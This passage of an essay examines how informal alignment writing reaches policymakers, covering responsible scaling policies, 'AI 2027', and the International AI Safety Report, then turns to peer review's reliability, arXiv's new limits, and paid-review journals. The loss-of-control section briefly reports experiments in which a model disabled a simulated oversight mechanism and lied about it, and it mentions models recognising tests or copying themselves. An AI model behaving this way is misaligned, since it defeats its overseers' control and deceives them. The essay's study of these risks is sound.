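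Policymakers had direct access to alignment ideas. Bostrom had sent the White House four research topics that he called "shovel ready", including scalable oversight and reward hacking, and MIRI's Andrew Critch had also sent a submission. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of both submissions, along with an interview in which President Obama saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. MIRI called the government's report "very promising" because it recommended investing in long-term research.

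The officials freely cited work that hadn't been peer reviewed, so lack of peer review doesn't explain the decision either. They quoted a long passage about a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide messes to earn its reward. The passage came from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a preprint that was then four months old. Its first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the safety workshop. The officials also relied on a post on the blogging site Medium to explain how an algorithm can become biased without anyone intending it.

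One of the reviewed papers the officials cited even helped the case for waiting. In a journal article that MIRI counts among its own papers, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined 95 predictions about when general AI would arrive. Most of the predictions, whenever they were made, put it about 20 years ahead. The officials used this finding to warn that AI forecasts are unreliable.

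Academic publication could still have mattered indirectly, because the officials deferred to experts. Stephen Smith, responding for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom had presented it. Sven Koenig, responding for another professional society's AI group, wrote that it was decades away and might never happen. If papers in AI journals had persuaded these researchers earlier, the White House might have received different advice. But Smith's complaint was that prominent people from other disciplines were spreading a false idea of what AI could do. He did not complain about a lack of review, and *Superintelligence* had come from a university press. He also asked the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, and the final report called for progress towards one.

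### Responsible scaling policies

The idea of responsible scaling policies began on the web and has since become part of the law. ARC Evals, a small non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published a web page on these policies on 26 September 2023. The group became independent that December under the name METR.

ARC Evals described a responsible scaling policy as a developer's statement of what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. For example, a developer might decide in advance that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs much stronger security, then test each new model for that ability. If a model has the ability before the security is ready, the developer stops deploying that model or stops training larger ones. METR's *Responsible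 Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also discusses how outsiders could check that a company was keeping its commitments and criticise changes to them.

According to *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and did so in the same month. The policy sorted models into safety levels, the lowest being for models that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a language model from 2018. ARC Evals wrote that it had already been consulting several parties on the idea, so the proposal had probably spread through conversation before it appeared on the web page.

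| Date | Step | Who carried it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy and the ARC Evals page | Evaluators and company staff |
| October 2023 | UK guidance puts "responsible capability scaling" first among nine safety practices | Civil servants preparing the Bletchley Park summit |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish similar frameworks under other names | Company safety teams |
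| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks | The British and South Korean governments |
| July 2025 | An EU code of practice includes a safety and security framework | Experts appointed by the European Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it | State senator Scott Wiener, after a report by academics whom the governor had convened |

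ARC Evals' idea went from a web page to Californian law in two years and three days. If ARC Evals had sent it to a journal first, it might not have appeared until after the Seoul summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions were turning some of these practices into legal requirements. The approach has also reached China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists a second version, dated July 2026, of a risk management framework by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI.

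The idea became weaker as outsiders adopted it. The most demanding part of ARC Evals' proposal was that developers commit to stopping under conditions stated in advance. California's law requires developers to publish their thresholds and protections and to follow what they publish, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

Few forum writers could have repeated this success. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that housed ARC Evals, had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders. Amodei, who spoke at the 2016 workshop, was by then Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The group also used ordinary channels to influence officials. As ARC Evals, it responded to a US government consultation on AI accountability, and later, as METR, it commented on a draft federal risk management profile for generative AI.

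### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Some informal texts reached people in power without first becoming company policy. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness", a series of long essays, on a personal website. He argued that AI could match human researchers by 2027 and that the US government would eventually have to run a project to build superintelligence. Ivanka Trump, a former White House adviser, recommended the essays on social media that September.

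Two months later, a commission that advises Congress on China gave as its top recommendation a programme to develop artificial general intelligence on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This resembles Aschenbrenner's prediction, but many people in Washington already saw AI as a contest with China, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the commissioners took the idea from the essays.

A reader in high office has commented directly on "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published online with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over AI research, and companies race to keep ahead of China. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone.

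The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast episode published on 15 May, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). His interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), followed six days later. In it, Vance said he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest. Few journal articles on any subject reach a vice president as quickly as this unreviewed web scenario, which Vance had read within seven weeks of its release.

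Vance had read "AI 2027" but did not commit to its advice. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance was unsure, because China might carry on and gain the advantage. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant the race in their scenario as a warning, since the same fear of China leads to the catastrophe.

No policy can be clearly traced to the scenario. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 was mainly about winning the race, although it also called for research on interpretability and control. More than a year after the interview, a Stanford summary of The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still called it unclear how Vance's views might translate into policy. These two texts show that a senior official can know of an informally published idea, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the official will act on it.

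### What the International AI Safety Report cites

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio chairs the resulting series, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The second edition came out in February 2026. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then reviewed a full draft. The report's writers decided which comments to accept.

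Bengio and colleagues did not require their sources to have been reviewed. They describe drawing on a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025. They mark with an asterisk any work published by an AI company or written mostly by company employees. This alerts readers to a possible conflict of interest, but readers have to check for themselves whether anyone reviewed the work.

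The report gives eight pages to loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, according to the report, systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The report notes that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the danger. It concludes, on the available evidence, that current systems could not yet cause loss of control.

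Given the uncertainty, the White House officials in 2016 thought that the concern should barely affect policy for the time being. Bengio and colleagues made no specific policy recommendations, but they wrote that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July 2026, also lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority.

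The sources suggest why the view changed. Of the 64 works that first appear in the loss-of-control section, 57 date from 2023 or later. Many describe experiments on recent models, which could not have been cited in 2016. In some of these experiments, a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about it. The section relies heavily on the experiments, but the dates alone don't prove that they changed minds, because writers on any fast-moving subject prefer recent work.

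Twenty-seven of the 64 works are preprints or company reports on arXiv, and none is a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The writers did cite web articles from Anthropic and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They may have trusted these articles because they recognised the organisations' names.

The writers use ideas from the forums but cite the papers that developed them. To explain goal misgeneralisation, they describe an agent that ran past a coin after the coin was moved, and cite the conference paper rather than the posts that led to it. They also cite a 2025 preprint on corrigibility co-written by Max Harms of MIRI, who had set out the same proposal in a series of LessWrong posts a year earlier.

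This is fairly good evidence that academic form helps an idea get cited in an official assessment. It is much weaker evidence that peer review helps, since many of the cited papers are preprints. There may also have been good reason to leave out the posts, since the coin experiment is more useful to a policymaker than the proposal for it. Forum writers could also influence the text without being cited. The informal reviewers included Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", as well as Hobbhahn and Gleave, the two safety researchers who doubted the value of conferences.

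### Stricter rules for climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has written rules on sources. Its 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim taken from a campaign group's report. After an outside review of its methods, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures.

Under the IPCC's rules (2018), authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use grey literature, such as reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but must take extra responsibility for checking its quality. If such a source isn't publicly or commercially available, they must supply a copy for reviewers. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs and social networking sites are "not acceptable sources".

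An IPCC for AI with the same rules could use a MIRI technical report or, after checking it, a preprint. It could not use "Simulators", the original logit lens post, or the Medium post that White House officials cited. It probably could not use Anthropic's research blog either. But if MIRI republished a LessWrong post word for word as a numbered report, the text would become eligible. Someone on the author team would still have to assess the report, but the ban on blogs depends on format, not on how carefully anyone has checked the contents.

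Climate scientists can work under the ban more easily because they have a large reviewed literature and because the physical processes they study, such as the melting of ice sheets, do not change with new product releases. In AI, a paper that spends two years in review may describe models that few people still use. If Bengio and colleagues had limited themselves to journals and conferences, they would have lost much of their evidence on whether models recognise when they are being tested or could copy themselves to other computers.

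### Officials who write for the forum

Some government researchers read the forum themselves. In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute posted its research agenda on the Alignment Forum. One of its researchers, Jacob Pfau, had co-written the paper on the coin experiment. The institute also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and its staff wrote several of the studies in the loss-of-control section.

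These officials have little trouble finding or understanding forum posts. Their presence fits Ahmed and colleagues' account of how the community's ideas spread, but it is weak evidence about officials without that background. A civil servant in a trade ministry who has to draft an AI rule may never have heard of the forum, and would probably ask the institute.

### How much evidence should a rule require?

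Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a prominent case for "evidence-based" AI policy in *Science* in July 2025. They wanted scientific evidence to inform rules on AI and the rules to produce more of it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers who examine companies' models. The call for "evidence-based" policy can still sound like a step toward governments acting only on reviewed findings, which would exclude informally published work by rule.

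Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already responded to earlier calls of this kind that February, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agreed that evidence is irreplaceable but argued that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They compared the debate to those over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when demands for better evidence helped industries delay regulation. They said the first goal of regulation should be to find and study the risks, listed 15 ways to do so, and found that seven governments, including those of China, the EU and the United States, could do substantially more.

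A high standard of proof can block worthwhile rules. Suppose a rule costs *C* whether or not a danger is real, and has probability *p* of preventing damage *D*. The rule is worth adopting on average when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. If the damage would be 100 times the cost of the rule, any chance above 1% is enough. An official who waits for 95% confidence would fail to act at probabilities between 1% and 95%, where the rule would be worthwhile.

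The same calculation can also mislead, because anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough *D*, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate *p* for an event that has never happened. In 2016 Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the White House that officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms unless the risk could be quantified. A rule may also fail to prevent the damage. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, which can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting, which can leave people exposed.

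The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to make companies disclose more, and neither proposes disregarding a finding because it is a preprint. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani also helped write the academics' report that preceded California's law, so an advocate of evidence-based policy contributed to regulation. The greater danger for informal work is that an official with no time to judge it will treat the lack of peer review as a reason to wait. But tobacco companies disputed peer-reviewed studies too, so publishing in a journal would not fully protect an unwelcome claim.

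### Review, intermediaries and events

Peer review made little direct difference in these cases. In each, somebody brought the idea to people in power. Amodei spoke at a workshop, company staff negotiated at summits, and Douthat gave Kokotajlo a large audience a few days before interviewing the vice president. This is consistent with the trials in which mayors and congressional offices responded to personal contact with researchers.

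Trusted intermediaries alone, however, did not get governments to act. In 2016 the alignment community had a famous book, a clear technical agenda and a speaker at a White House workshop, but officials still postponed the issue. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the British government had brought other governments and the leading AI companies together for a summit at Bletchley Park. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that proposals are often not adopted for years, until a problem and a political opportunity occur together. Responsible scaling policies fit that pattern, since they appeared five weeks before the summit and gave ministers something specific to ask of companies.

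Events also changed the views of intermediaries such as Bengio, who was not prominent among those warning about loss of control in 2016. He has said that ChatGPT made him think human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had expected. Governments then chose him to chair their report. Academic papers may have prepared him to take the argument seriously, but the timing suggests that the technology changed his mind.

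Elected politicians respond to voters as well as to experts. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the policy analyst Anton Leicht told ChinaTalk that many policymakers were "still hiding" on AI. He expected them to wait for polls showing how much people cared, so better-referenced research would not have helped them decide whether to speak up.

Review could matter more to governments that have no alignment researchers to consult. Bengio's panel includes representatives of Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, as well as the United Kingdom. An official in a country without its own AI safety institute may depend on assessments like Bengio's, and therefore on the papers their writers chose to cite.

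## What a reviewed paper costs and how reliable review is

Forum writers who want academics or officials to cite their ideas usually have to turn their posts into papers, which takes time away from research. But in 2022 the AI researcher Jan Brauner argued on LessWrong that many posts could go on arXiv almost unchanged, and that submitting one could take less than an hour if everything went well. One commenter, who had 28 papers on arXiv, usually needed less than 15 minutes.

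Submitting a text to arXiv is quick if it already looks like a paper, but few forum posts do. Neel Nanda submitted a PDF of a post on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. arXiv's moderators rejected it as a "blog post", and also rejected a version in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most computer scientists use, without giving a reason. A paper on the same research passed peer review at ICLR 2023. The moderators also rejected a PDF of Steven Byrnes's introductory series on the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes wasn't sure whether they disliked the layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects, and he put the series on another repository.

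### The hours behind three conversions

David Manheim, who had helped to convert the Goodhart taxonomy, replied to Brauner with figures for three preprints that began on the forums.

| Work | Hours on the original | Hours to convert it | Citations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of Goodhart failure | Well under 300 | About 100 | 57 |
| Report of a large project to model AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 | A few dozen | None found |
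| Reasons for working on agent foundations | Under 20 | About 110 to 150 | None found |

Most of these are estimates from memory, and the two uncited preprints were still recent. Only Issa Rice, who wrote the post on agent foundations, kept a log. Rice spent 89 hours on the conversion, several times as long as on writing the post, although much of the reading and thinking had come earlier. Manheim added 20 to 60 hours and put the total closer to 150, which is about the top of the range of 109 to 149 hours that the two figures give.

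Manheim thought that much of this time had improved the work, because it went on writing more, making figures and adding citations. He saw no such value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with page margins and diagram code. Neither of them recorded how long each task took. Language models can now do most of the formatting, so a conversion today should take fewer hours, and most of the hours saved would be ones Manheim thought wasted.

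Peer review then adds a wait. NeurIPS took four months in 2021, from the submission deadline on 28 May to decisions on 28 September, and journals are often slower. Authors can do other work while they wait, and a preprint lets others read the paper, so a month in review is a much smaller loss than a month of writing.

### When a conversion is worth the time

Suppose a researcher writes twelve substantial posts a year, and each takes 150 hours to convert into a paper. Converting all of them would take 1,800 hours, or 45 forty-hour weeks, which leaves almost no time to write the posts. The best two would take 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks.

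A conversion is worthwhile if it prompts work by people who would otherwise have missed the idea, and that work is worth more than the research the author gives up. Let *h* be the hours needed and *r* the value of an hour of the author's research. Let *p* be the chance that the server or venue accepts the paper, *n* the number of extra people who would then build on it, and *v* the average value of what each contributes. The author should convert the post when

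*p* × *n* × *v* > *h* × *r*

If converting a post into a paper takes 150 hours, the chance of acceptance is one half, and each extra person contributes as much as 100 hours of the author's own research, then *n*, the number of extra people an accepted paper brings in, has to be greater than 3 for the conversion to be worthwhile. An author who expects six extra people from the best post, four from the next and at most two from each of the others should convert only the best two. If software cut the work to 50 hours, the threshold would fall to one person and more of the posts would be worth converting.

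The formula leaves out some benefits. Hours that improve the idea for its existing readers aren't wasted, and an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. The value *v* should also include benefits to everyone else, which Manheim thought authors tend to ignore.

The number that matters most, *n*, is also the hardest to estimate. The Goodhart preprint's 57 citations are only a rough guide, because citing an idea takes less commitment than building on it, and some of the people who cited the preprint might have cited the post if there had been no preprint. Other readers would never have seen a post. One of Brauner's commenters used to summarise evidence for decision makers in government and industry, and almost always left out work that wasn't in Google Scholar or a publication repository. A preprint would have been enough to meet that requirement.

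### One paper, two committees

Peer review also involves a good deal of chance. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent the same 166 papers to two independent committees, which made different acceptance decisions on 43 of them (25.9%). They repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reported disagreement on 23.0%. The table shows the decisions in 2021.

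| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted as many papers as it did but chosen them at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Review therefore reduced disagreement by only about a third compared with random selection.

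The committees agreed much more about which papers to reject. If one rejected a paper, the other had about an 85% chance of rejecting it too, though most submissions are rejected anyway. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting good ones.

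Readers can still learn something from an acceptance. In 2021 a randomly chosen submission had about a 23% chance of being accepted by a given committee, while one that the other committee had already accepted had about a 49% chance. Authors learn less from a rejection. A paper that half of all possible committees would accept needs two submissions on average, or about eight months in review at NeurIPS speed. An early alignment writer who went back to blogging after one conference rejection might have given up on a publishable paper.

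These experiments don't show how often reviewers miss mistakes. Committees also judge whether a paper is new and important, so two committees can agree that a result is correct and still disagree about whether to publish it. Such disagreements may hurt unusual work more than small improvements to familiar methods, but the experiments didn't test alignment papers separately.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees, which disagreed on 20–25% of papers. Differences in quality between papers explained only 38–58% of the variation in scores. Huang found no clear trend in disagreement, although annual submissions had grown about 24-fold. The work is exploratory, and when Huang compared the method with the 2021 experiment, it somewhat understated disagreement.

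### Reviews and papers written by AI

Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran it on the papers and reviews for ICLR 2026. The software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors seemed to rely on AI less, since the software classified 61% of papers as mostly human-written and only 9% as more than half AI-generated. Pangram benefits from concern about AI-written text, but it checked for false alarms by testing the software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

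*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which used a separate detector, also reports that a growing share of peer reviews are AI-generated. Its estimates mainly capture reviews that people hardly edited, so they probably understate how many reviewers used AI. Some conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their prose but not to form a judgment, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that they can't currently enforce this distinction.

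An AI-written review may be good, and a strong model may catch errors that a tired human would miss. But an author can get the same comments from the same model in a few minutes without submitting to a conference. Acceptance is supposed to add the judgment of independent experts, and it adds less of that when the experts have a model do the reviewing. The usual measure of reliability, how often two committees agree, could also become misleading. Committees that rely on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so they will disagree less often without being right more often.

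### Review is not replication

Reviewers usually read a paper without repeating its experiments. In the July 2026 pilot described earlier, Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and other safety tests, two about interpretability and one about robustness. Nine discussed their limitations openly, but only four reported results for the worst case or under deliberate attack, and one met the standard for transparency.

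The zero is partly due to the measure. Other researchers usually replicate a result after it appears, so a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. But its authors could have asked an outside group to audit the work or try to break it before release, and none of the ten papers mentioned such a check. Navaie is now coding at least 30 papers with a second coder, which should give a firmer figure. For now, an official who assumes someone has verified an alignment result just because it appears in a paper will often be wrong.

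### How arXiv has narrowed the preprint route

A preprint avoids both the delay and the randomness of peer review, and the Goodhart taxonomy reached economists as a preprint alone. But arXiv has never accepted everything. Its *Policies for specific content types* list opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things it typically refuses. arXiv would probably have refused Matthew Barnett's keys-and-chests post because it proposed an experiment he had not run.

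In October 2025 arXiv announced in a notice, *Attention Authors*, that it would consider computer science review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. A position paper argues for a view rather than mainly reporting new results. The technology news site 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month because language models had made them easy to produce. arXiv had never formally accepted either type, but moderators had let good ones through. The Decoder, which covers AI news, reported that ordinary research papers were unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

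This rule most affects surveys of alignment research and conceptual arguments about why AI could be dangerous. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" both went on arXiv without peer review. Neither mainly reports new results, and a moderator today might class either as a position paper. Researchers can still immediately post experimental work like the paper on emergent misalignment. In the 2023 debate, several researchers recommended preprints as a way to get academic form without peer review, but that advice may no longer work for conceptual papers in computer science.

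Since 21 January 2026, anyone posting to a section of arXiv for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established author in the field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish, much of it AI-generated.

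Independent alignment writers without a university address already needed an endorser, so the rule changes more for students, and for academics such as philosophers who want to post in computer science for the first time. An endorser only has to check that the work suits the field and that the author knows the basics, not that the work is correct. A writer who knows published alignment researchers can easily get an endorsement, but someone working alone has to persuade a stranger, whatever kind of alignment paper they have written.

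In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026). After a ban ends, the author's papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. Anyone who uses a language model to add citations to a forum post and submits it to arXiv without checking them risks a ban.

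arXiv's latest change limits how much each person can submit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) reported that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October, each submitter may send in up to two papers a calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. theHigherGeometer (2026) adds, in a summary posted on a social network for mathematicians, that rejected submissions count towards the limit but papers submitted by a co-author do not. Boboris called the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

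Few alignment writers will notice the limit, since even the hypothetical researcher who converts twelve posts a year submits only one a month. The limit mainly rules out an idea raised under Brauner's post, that someone else could select, format and submit suitable posts on the writers' behalf, because a single account can now submit at most 24 a year. The limit might also help careful authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that moderators were spending so much time on bad papers that good ones could wait "days or weeks".

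All these rules are responses to language models, which can now produce the appearance of a tidy paper in minutes. When such a paper took a hundred hours to prepare, the effort was some evidence that its authors were serious, which is partly why Muehlhauser wanted the Singularity Institute to write papers in 2011. Converting informal work into a paper takes less time now than when Rice kept a log, but readers can infer less from the academic form about the care behind it.

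### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can show that a result is correct without relying on a venue or a reputation by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at Lean's core rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Anyone can run this check on an ordinary computer, and it works the same way whether a professor, an amateur or an AI model wrote the proof.

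In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for help checking a difficult proof that he and Dustin Clausen had written, because he still had small doubts about it. He asked on the blog of the Xena Project, which Kevin Buzzard started to bring Lean to other mathematicians. By July 2022 Johan Commelin and a team of volunteers had written the proof in Lean, and the program accepted it.

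People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the paper describes, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. They also have to judge whether the result is interesting. But a mathematician with no reputation no longer needs a referee to vouch for the proof.

Some alignment work could use the same method. The formula for regressional Goodhart failure is a theorem about bell curves, and agent foundations researchers prove results about idealised agents. But most early alignment writing did not consist of theorems. One example is the argument from instrumental convergence that almost any capable system will resist being switched off. Once someone had defined the terms, Lean could confirm in an instant that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true of real AI systems. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed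 doubted that they are, and only experiments and judgment can answer those doubts.

The same limit applies to functional decision theory, although it has more mathematics in it. Anyone writing it in Lean would have had to supply the definition that Schwarz later found missing, or state that there was none, so the gap would have shown years earlier. But writing the theory in Lean would not have determined which definition to use, and no proof could have settled whether Schwarz's blackmail victim should pay the dollar.

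## Journals and forums that try to combine speed with review

People have to read and judge most claims in alignment writing because a proof checker cannot settle them. Alignment researchers have tried several ways to organize this review without a conference's months of delay, and in 2026 they set up their own journal.

### Comments, votes and the yearly review

A forum post is first reviewed by whoever reads it. Readers can comment within minutes and vote the post up or down, and votes from established users count for more. Posts that appear on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum show a second score from Alignment Forum members. A year after Hubinger published the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), it had 416 points on LessWrong, 137 from Alignment Forum members, and 100 comments. Many people thought the essay worth reading, but a reader from another field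 can't tell from these numbers whether any expert checked the argument, because voters give no reasons and the best criticism may be far down the comment thread.

Alignment Forum membership is a check on authors rather than on individual posts, and outsiders cannot easily find out how a member earned the right to post.

Every December, LessWrong users also nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write short reviews of them and vote. According to LessWrong's notice on *Announcing ILIAD*, a 2024 conference announcement, the site features the top fifty or so posts, and its staff hope the process judges lasting value better than ordinary votes do. Hubinger's essay had plenty of votes, but a prediction market gave it only a 25% chance of reaching the top fifty. By the time of the review, users know whether anyone found an idea useful. But a post waits one to two years for it, about as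 long as at a slow journal, and a high ranking would mean little to a hiring committee.

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to write reviews of Alignment Forum posts that were more like referee reports than the usual comments. Shimi had noticed that forum readers, himself included, mostly commented on whatever related to their own research and seldom assessed a whole post. They published long reviews of at least two posts. One of the posts, by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of "AI 2027", discussed what researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power. The reviewers hoped to develop guidelines for an official review system, but no such system followed.

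*An Alignment Journal* complains that trends and hype can still misdirect reviewers' attention on forums and preprint servers. Academic employers also give experts no credit for reviewing a post, so experts have little reason to spend a day on one that nobody is discussing. The journal's organisers offer no figures, but the complaint is plausible because votes help decide which posts people see on the forums.

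### Why Distill stopped

Distill, the online journal that published the early research on circuits, opened in 2017. Outside researchers reviewed its articles and could sign their reports, which the editors made public. The articles were web pages with interactive diagrams. Distill also published alignment work that would have seemed odd at most machine-learning conferences. "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, argued that researchers should test some alignment methods on people before machines were capable enough to be tested.

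The editors paused the journal in July 2021, and it has not resumed. In a statement, they said they were volunteers and were burning out. They had spent 50 hours or more improving some of the early articles. This help also conflicted with their role as judges, because an editor who has rebuilt an article can't easily assess it impartially. They had also come to doubt that authors needed a journal, since most could publish the same kind of article on their own websites.

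Chris Olah, a co-founder of Distill, later self-published his team's articles on circuits at Anthropic, but an unknown writer has no famous employer to attract readers. Distill's experience is better evidence of how much work such a journal takes. Its editors gave readers unusually clear articles and public reviews, but could not keep doing so with unpaid labour.

### Paying reviewers at ODYSSEY

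ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematical theory of alignment. Its organisers collected nine workshop papers from the first conference, in 2024, into proceedings. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes them as a bridge between the Alignment Forum and academia. For the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in Berkeley in August 2025, the organisers offered to pay reviewers. They also asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary that includes the paper's weaknesses.

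Reviewers earned $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. A paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the abstract. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts, although the organisers had feared it.

The reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suspected that paying for the whole exchange might help, though they could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conference deadline. By April 2026 they had not sent the payments or surveyed the reviewers. All reviewers had the same offer, so the trial can't show whether unpaid reviewers would have done worse.

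The abstracts are more encouraging. In one paper, Abram Demski tried to prove when an agent using updateless decision theory would not want to modify itself. In the reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann praised the paper's attempt to define a fair decision problem, but warned that the formalism is dense, that the theorems need strong assumptions and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. A philosopher deciding whether to read the paper could learn all this in a few minutes. But reviewer abstracts accompany only accepted papers, so they would not have made Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory public. Readers saw those in 2018 only because he chose to put his referee report on his blog.

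### The Alignment Journal

Several people involved in ILIAD then planned a permanent journal, with the physicist Jess Riedel and the former government research scientist Dan MacKinlay as managing editors. They want papers that deserve closer checking than a blog post gets but are unlikely to be accepted by a machine-learning conference, for example because they don't improve scores on a standard benchmark. They chose a journal over a conference partly to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, whereas a conference would draw many of its reviewers from its authors.

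The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of an established machine-learning conference, began accepting submissions all year round in October. Its editors explained that having to assign every reviewer at once had led them to choose people who were available but not necessarily experts.

In April 2026 the Alignment Journal proposed paying reviewers $100 per review plus $20 per page. It would double that sum for an excellent review and add $100 for each week the reviewer beat a four-week deadline. The table applies these rates to a 20-page paper.

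| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $100 + 20 × $20 = $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | None | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | None | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two excellent reviews of this paper, each delivered two weeks early, would cost $2,700 including the abstract, slightly below the roughly $3,000 the organisers consider reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on review would add 1.5% to 6%.

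The organisers admit that payment could backfire. Editors might reward their friends, and other academics might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some reviewers can't accept payment, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The journal would offer to donate their fee to charity, which the organisers concede is a much weaker incentive. Government researchers are among the reviewers best placed to take an idea into policy.

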